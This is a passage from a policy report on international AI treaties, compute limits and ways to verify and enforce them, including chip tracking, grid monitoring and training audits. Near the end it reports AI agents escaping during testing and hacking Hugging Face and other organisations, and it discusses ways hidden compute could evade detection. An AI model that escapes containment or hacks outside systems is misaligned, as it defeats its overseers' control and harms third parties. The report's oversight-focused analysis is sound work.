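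The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. A doctoral student working on medical images who happened to find a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute would have to report it through a secure channel and could not publish it. American law has treated some nuclear information this way since 1946, though the courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech.

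Scher and colleagues think governments could police such a ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But AI systems now do some of this research, as Amodei noted in September 2026, and interviews with researchers would not reveal what the systems were working on. The draft assumes that existing models can't do much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if these models could, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Monitoring use would be much more intrusive, and it may already be necessary.

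The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and both would have to agree to every decision. They could amend the treaty without a vote by anyone else. Either could block a surprise inspection of its own data centres, though the other's intelligence services would still monitor them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, instead gives the council 15 members with one vote each. The treaty's members would elect ten of them, and those ten votes would be enough to order an inspection in either country even if both governments objected. This is fairer to other countries, but the United States and China would be less likely to sign it.

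The strongest objection to the treaty is that it would hold back benefits for decades, including cures that more capable general-purpose models might help find. Its proponents reply that people could keep using today's models and that companies could still build specialised tools for medicine and science. They also think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the delay. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, while most saw a smaller chance. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a five-year pause would remove most of it, has good reason to want a less restrictive treaty.

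### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international organisation with the world's only advanced AI facility. Member governments would outlaw training AI with more than a set amount of compute anywhere else and require cloud companies to block it. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the facility would study how to control very capable AI and spread the benefits worldwide.

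A monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry, because a laboratory without rivals could stop training for a year to fix a safety problem without the risk of losing customers to a competitor.

But the laboratory itself could become a danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one member state. *Taking control* proposes democratic oversight, but members would first have to agree on who votes, who can dismiss the director and who guards the weights. The host country could also seize the computers. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants across several countries for this reason, but doing the same with AI would mean more copies of a model's weights, each of which could be stolen.

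A milder version of the same objection applies to Scher and colleagues' treaty, since it would let governments track chips and researchers. They reply that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't help a country choose between two kinds of concentrated power.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that the two leading countries, the United States and China, jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Two governments can agree more easily than a hundred, but other countries might then depend on them for the best AI.

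### Certifying countries

Other designs leave advanced AI legal and put pressure on countries with weak rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the country's regulator would license frontier models (for example, those above 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's treaty would ban training at the level where this plan would require a licence.

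The idea of certifying countries comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't impose penalties, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Under the AI proposal, member countries would refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

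Members might have to write these bans into law to keep their own certification. The penalties would then apply automatically, and a government would have to take deliberate action to avoid imposing them. Punishing a country that breaks a treaty usually harms the country that does it, so each government otherwise waits for another to act.

It would be difficult to tell which AI was used to make a product. If China were uncertified and a German carmaker used Kimi K3.1 Pro to help design a brake, customs officers would find no trace of the model in the brake. A strict ban would also hurt every company that uses free Chinese models. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export-control rules to adapt. The ban would work better for services such as chatbot subscriptions, because a regulator can find out who runs the service and where.

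A poor country could also lose its access to markets because it can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies on such a country's behalf, at its request, and help it build its own regulator. ICAO already does something similar. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. This is a good solution as long as richer members pay for it.

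National regulators would keep inspecting companies in their own countries, so the United States would not have to show OpenAI's methods to foreign officials. That makes the scheme easier to accept than most, but other countries would have to trust American regulators to be strict with American companies. The scheme also excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, which may be the AI that rivals fear most.

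### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries, adapted from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would commit to regulating dangerous frontier models at home, sharing the benefits of safe ones, especially with poorer countries, and stopping non-members from getting dangerous models or the means to build them.

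The club's power would come from control over chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models.

Countries that receive benefits would help decide what form these take, such as cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe recognises that a country could take chips and model weights and then leave the club. The club could avoid this by offering access over the internet, which it can cut off, but the poorer members would then still depend on the richer ones.

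Excluding China is a more serious problem. Harvard JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* supports the plan but warns that excluded countries might learn to make their own chips and form a rival coalition. It suggests inviting any country that could become technologically independent, even if it doesn't share all the members' values. O'Keefe largely concedes that the plan will be seriously weakened if China builds its own chip industry and doesn't join. But China would be very unlikely to join a club meant to preserve an American lead, so the founders would have to offer China a real share of the decisions.

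### Agreeing on principles first

A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets out shared goals and leaves the difficult details to later agreements, called protocols. The Council of Europe's convention uses the same name, but Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose something much more ambitious. Countries would first agree to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make the largest decisions about its future together. They would then negotiate a safety protocol with four tiers:

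| Global risk from a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common rule |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international laboratory may build and run it |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until safeguards improve |

A political council would set the limits between tiers, and a scientific commission would estimate how dangerous each type of model was. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. The laboratory might have little to do if safety research went well. If capabilities advanced faster than safeguards, the treaty would allow a ban without a new negotiation.

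Putting a model in the right tier would be difficult. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable method exists for AI. If experts put a model's chance of causing a global catastrophe anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would act on the higher figure. They hope this rule would push developers to improve the measurements, but until then it could send most new frontier models to the international laboratory.

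Countries could also sign the principles without joining the protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 UN climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for cutting emissions. By contrast, every country has joined both the 1985 ozone convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, whereas there may be no substitute for frontier AI.

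Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose letting a core group adopt the safety protocol first, with everyone else joining later. They admit this would take an arguably unprecedented level of cooperation. They find some hope in the United States and China both having signed the Bletchley Declaration, though its promises were far weaker.

### What the companies propose

The plans from AI companies are mostly for American rules. In the summer of 2026, Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic each published one. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considered too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have,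 and Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training as well as releases. Under his proposal, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

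This differs from the general pause that Amodei rejects, because engineers could keep working with older models. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave that model about one month to help build its successor. Testers could use the wait to look for dangerous behaviour before the model had influenced the next one. Few existing rules restrict what a company does with a model internally, so this would be useful. But a Chinese company without such a rule could gain ground with every generation, and Congress can't prevent that alone.

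OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. A national law or a treaty could set these limits, but they would achieve little if they bound only American companies. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Governments would still have to decide who could enforce that principle.

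Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The second point is a good reason to exempt models with little dangerous ability, but not the leading developers.

American rules could still become part of an international system. An agency like the one Amodei describes could serve as the national regulator that Trager and colleagues' proposed organisation would certify. Foreign developers would have to satisfy the agency to sell in the United States. But allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June might hesitate to join a system that Washington controls.

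### A dangerous model from outside the agreement

Suppose a country that has joined none of these agreements announces a model whose hacking ability far exceeds what members consider tolerable. A company there trained it with 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to publish the weights in two weeks.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the model's training compute would matter more than its hacking ability, because unauthorised training above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. They would have to explain publicly why they were acting and what would make them stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack would have made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons, a strike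 could lead to far more deaths than the model would.

Under country certification, members would refuse the country's AI products and could stop selling it chips. They could act quickly if their laws already required these measures, but the economic damage would build up over months, too slowly to prevent the weights' release. The measures would mainly discourage other countries from trying the same thing.

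Chips for Peace would let members cut off a country's access to new chips and cloud computing, although the chips already in the country would keep working. Members could also offer the country membership, with access to their models and financial help, if it kept its model weights private. This offer might be the most likely to work within two weeks, but it could also encourage other countries to announce dangerous models in the hope of a similar deal.

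Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so members would need to spend those two weeks repairing the software that the model could attack, whatever else they tried.

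## How compliance could be verified

Members of an agreement can respond to a breach only if they find out about it, and the evidence they need depends on the promise. If a government promised that nobody in its country would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for every large group of AI chips in the country. If it promised that its companies would test every frontier model before release, inspectors would need evidence that a company tested the same model it later released. A ban on certain kinds of research is harder to check, because the research may need only a few chips and leave no product behind.

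Vague promises are impossible to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn shared goals into concrete, verifiable claims. The Paris Call's promise to disclose capabilities is not yet such a claim, since it names no recipient or date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that even proof that a model stayed under a compute limit does not settle whether the limit dealt with the danger.

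### Acquisition, detection and escape

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks. Governments have to stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the agreement's control, detect the chips already outside it, and prevent anyone from using the chips under control to break the rules.

They sorted the measures in eight published proposals this way and found that most attention had gone to preventing escape. They expect detection to fail first, because a hidden data centre gets harder to find as it shrinks, while a registered chip stays on the register however small the forbidden training run becomes.

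The three parts also affect each other. If every new chip is registered, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts; otherwise, they have to keep searching.

The table lists the main methods. The last column mostly follows Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | How intrusive | Available now? |
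|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Who bought a chip and where it should be | Where it really is, or what it is doing | Slightly: commercial records | Trade data, yes; a global registry, no |
| Location checks by signal | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | Slightly | Soon, in software |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites; what any site computes | Hardly: needs no permission | Yes |
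| Electricity data | Heavy, steady loads | Whether the load is AI, without other evidence | Moderately: needs customers' records | Yes, for rough detection |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and of what type | What the chips did before the visit | Very | Yes |
| Re-running parts of training | That a declared run happened as described | Runs that nobody declared | Very, unless the check hides the data | No |
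| Chips and sensors that report use | How much work chips do, and perhaps what kind | Anything about chips without them | Moderately to very | Only in basic forms |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, false records | Anything that nobody will talk about | Moderately | Yes |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure meters inside chips, are also the least mature.

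### How large a forbidden training run is

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and about 4×10¹⁴ useful ones in practice. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the number of chips needed to finish a run of *F* operations in that time is

chips = *F* / (4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶)

Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), counting its share of the server and the cooling.

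| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Likely cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts (MW) | Large cooling towers |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Satellites can find the largest of these sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A building that houses 10,000 H100s may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have a row of cooling towers. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. At 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample.

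That is a single test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think governments cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden cluster exists, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes a 40 MW site today would need less than 10 MW in about nine months and 0.4 MW in 2.6 years. If it falls only threefold a year, those times become 15 months and 4.2 years. More efficient chips shorten them further. The newest servers need roughly half as much power as the H100 for the same work, so a 10²⁶ run on them would start at about 20 MW.

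An agreement that keeps its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP therefore stays fairly easy to check, but it gradually stops covering the capability it was meant for. If members keep lowering the limit to prevent this, they have to find ever smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit at which satellites are already of little use.

### Following the chips

Governments have a better chance of tracking AI chips than of finding the data centers that house them, because few companies can make the chips. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. A registry would record each chip's identity at the factory, then every sale, move and disposal. If a factory refused to take part, members of the agreement could cut off its supply of ASML's lithography machines.

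Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for about 35 clusters that could each finish a 10²⁶ run in 100 days, or about 3,500 that could each finish a 10²⁴ run in the same time. Most of these chips are probably used for ordinary work by owners who haven't been asked about them.

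Sales records can also be false. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, a registry would have listed those chips under the wrong owner.

A location check gives some independent evidence. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

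CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and recommends combining the signals with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the secret digital key it uses to prove its identity. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

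The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate, would require exported AI chips to have security features, which could include regular location checks. The bill serves American export controls, so China would have little reason to trust the results of those checks. A treaty would need servers that both sides could inspect, and it would also have to cover chips in the United States.

### Finding small clusters through the grid

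Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's draft would start to require registration. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily. In a measured sample, only 0.8% of buildings averaging more than 50 kW did.

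Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, each using about 20–40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on its customers' meters, and sent people to look where the two didn't match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

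At a site that already uses a lot of electricity for other purposes, a small cluster would not stand out. Parshall counts about 235,000 such sites in the United States. Inspectors would have to visit a random selection, and their chance of finding at least one cluster is

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ

where *N* is the number of possible sites, *n* is how many they visit and *m* is the number of hidden clusters. Parshall gives the group two years to finish its run and assumes a less precise kind of arithmetic that roughly doubles each chip's speed. A 10²⁶ run then needs about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding one if they visited about 2,650 sites a year. A 10²⁵ run needs only 13 clusters, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

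For 10²⁴, two clusters would be enough, so by the same formula inspectors would have to visit more than three quarters of the 235,000 sites. Random inspection therefore works well only against large conspiracies.

These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises a cluster, the site draws its power from the grid and nobody has tampered with the meters. Parshall's method therefore suits a government checking companies in its own country. A rival government could use it only if it trusted the data, and the state that runs the grid may itself be running the secret project.

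### Inside a declared data centre

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and seals, and return to check that none have been removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the host country allowed it. These inspections would not reveal what the chips were computing.

There would also be too few inspectors to station one in every building. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied the inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties. International organisations used cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The paper recommends that AI inspections likewise begin with continuous monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong. Unusual readings should trigger some visits automatically,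 since governments are often unwilling to accuse a powerful state.

Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

#### Re-running part of the training

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a data centre had computed. As Ansari describes it, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the snapshot. The developer gives the hashes to the verifier during training but keeps the snapshots. Later, the verifier picks a few stretches of the training run at random and repeats them with the declared code and data, to check that each stretch leads from one snapshot to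 the next. The developer cannot replace the snapshots afterwards because the new ones would not match the hashes.

The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of a long run. If 5% of its segments were falsely reported, checking 60 at random would catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time.

This can confirm that a declared run is genuine, but it can't rule out an undeclared run on the same chips, so the verifier also has to account for all the chips' time. Suppose a site with 29,000 chips operates for 100 days, or 2.9 million chip-days, and checks confirm declared work for 2.8 million of them. The missing 100,000 chip-days could have produced about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. That gap is harmless under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could hide a serious violation of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A lower limit therefore requires much more accurate accounts from declared sites and a more thorough search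 for hidden ones.

Ansari rates this method as needing more research, and Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient version to later work. Some recent designs collect the evidence outside the chips, so neither side has to trust the chips' maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched this record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that verifiers examine random samples of such records in rooms with no outside connection.

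#### Chips and sensors that report their use

The H100 chip already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so at least five and a half years in total. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold in that time.

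Sensors attached to existing chips could arrive sooner. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, which alternated between idling, answering requests and training a small model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, which was idling and answering requests. In a test, the detector caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

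That result is impressive for one chip, but if 29,000 chips each had a separate detector with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 3,300 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine the readings. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If that recording is faulty, the detector can miss training without any warning sign. Verifiers can check for this by running training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every faulty recording.

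### People who know

A secret project needs people to build it, maintain it and pay its bills, and any of them could report it. Parshall estimates that 130 small clusters would keep at least one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians and building staff might also notice the equipment and report it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, and check what staff say against other interviews and the records.

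*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from scientific advisers to the UN, lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods and states that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Whistleblowing costs little and needs no new technology. How well it works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are. A company with 5,000 employees would struggle to hide a large forbidden project. An intelligence agency with 50 carefully chosen staff might succeed, so a lack of reports from its staff would not prove compliance.

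### Whether a company tested the model it released

Verifiers can check a promise to test before release without searching a whole country. They need to establish that the tests happened before the release and that the company tested and released the same model. Scher and Thiergart call this the problem of authenticity. One way to solve it would be:

1. The developer computes a hash of the finished model's weights and gives it to the regulator.
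2. The testers confirm that the model in front of them has that hash, run the tests and sign a dated record.
3. After release, someone checks that the model serving customers has the same hash.

The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer gives away very little. For an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the file can do the last step. If the model stays on its developer's servers, that step requires either an inspector or a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which program it is running, and on what data, without revealing either. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari reports that it does not yet support work spread over several chips, which rules it out for most frontier models.

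Developers often adjust a model after release, and changing a single weight produces a new hash, so members would have to decide which changes require a new test. They would also need to record the filters and tools deployed with the model, since removing a filter can make the same weights much more dangerous.

A matching hash cannot show that the tests were any good, that the model behaved normally during them, or that the company has no untested model in use. To rule out an untested model, verifiers would have to monitor every chip capable of running one, which again raises the difficulties of finding hidden chips. Still, a dated test of a named model is the easiest of the three promises to verify, and governments could start with it while the other methods develop.

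### Restrictions on research

Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, lists 28 ways to support a ban on some AI research, similar to the ban in that draft. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as today's AI companies. Five check the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

The main difficulty is that some AI research needs little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s use about as much electricity as nine American households. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to register a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

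Many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which are worth keeping. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had declared or published. A secret group might still invent a new method, but testing it on a large declared cluster would risk discovery.

Scher favours automated checks for declared companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when something looked like forbidden research, so they would rarely see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system read the right code every time and that nobody had tricked it. Human auditors could also work inside the company.

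Researchers would also obey the law for ordinary reasons, such as fear of prison or of losing their careers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on forbidden research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies mainly to human researchers. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer human experts who might reveal it, and it can copy the AI researchers it already has. But governments can monitor an AI system's every step without violating anyone's privacy, if they know where it is running.

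Scher remains unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed declarations quickly, but most methods of checking what chips are doing need more research. A state that can search researchers' homes, read their messages and block their publications could also use those powers against political opponents. This danger is a strong reason to prefer limits on training and release, which require much less surveillance of individuals, unless governments become convinced that those limits are not enough.

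### Checking without seeing the secrets

Checking even a limit on training could expose a company's methods or a state's military work, and Coe and Vaynman found that fear of such exposure can prevent a deal that both sides want. *Privacy-preserving computation* might reduce that fear. As Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program on the right data.

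Suppose the United States and China agree on a program that reads a data centre's records and adds up the compute used in each training run. A Chinese company could run the program on its own records and hand over one line stating that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. American inspectors would learn nothing about the model's design or purpose. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, China could then accept closer monitoring before that monitoring endangered its security.

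The program would give a false answer if the records were false. The proof therefore has to start from evidence that the company could not invent, such as the gateway's time-stamped hashes or readings from a sealed sensor. The parties would also have to limit the number of questions, because someone who can ask thousands can piece together a secret from the answers.

There are two main ways to produce the proof. A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics alone, so neither side has to trust a machine, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. The other way is to use a computer that both sides have inspected and guard together, which runs the agreed program on the records and releases only the result. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines a data centre of this kind with simple monitoring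 hardware in ordinary data centres. It concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

The engineering could plausibly be finished on that timetable, but the politics would probably take longer. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Each government would want to know who designed the chips, who wrote the software and who had been alone in the building. China and the United States would each worry about chips designed in the other country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out plausible answers to the technical problems it identifies, but says that determined states could probably get round chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

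Work on verification would have to begin before a treaty, as it did with the instruments for nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems in AI would be no harder than those arms controllers have already managed, provided that governments first develop private, secure and affordable checks and set up a partial system they can quickly expand. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could build a small shared facility and try to check the training of a model whose weights, code and data were already public. Experts from both countries could then attack the verification system freely without putting secrets at risk.

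## Enforcement and withdrawal

Once inspectors or whistleblowers expose a breach, the available responses depend on who committed it. Suppose a treaty requires each member to make its developers test frontier models before release.

| Failure | Example | Who can act | Main tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company breaks national law | A developer skips the tests | Its regulator, or a court | Fines, orders, a ban on sales | The penalty may be tiny next to the profit |
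| A state fails to police its companies | The regulator knows and does nothing | Other members | Public listing, limits on that country's products | Weakness and bad faith look alike |
| A state breaks or leaves the agreement | A government trains a forbidden model, or withdraws | Other members; the UN Security Council | Trade measures, loss of chips or models, sabotage | Punishing a great power is costly and dangerous |

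### Fines and orders against companies

The European Commission has the strongest powers, which include restricting access to a general-purpose model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million risks up to €15 million.

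Orders to restrict or withdraw a model may matter more than fines. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product, though not downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

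The Commission has started to use these powers. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, though it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any general-purpose model developer by early December.

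American state penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, which works out at about $1 million every 13 minutes.

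The law also has an enforcement gap for smaller companies. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million could ignore both duties without facing a fine under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so New York will be able to punish a company for hiding a danger but not simply for releasing a dangerous model.

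Small fines can still have some effect, because a court finding that a company lied about safety might drive away customers or help investors sue. But a company that expects to earn billions from being first has little reason to delay a release to avoid a $1 million fine.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so this one could still rest on a breach of SB 53.

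California's complaint against OpenAI centres on the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27.

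OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as mostly public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

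The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californian users, the penalty would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants.

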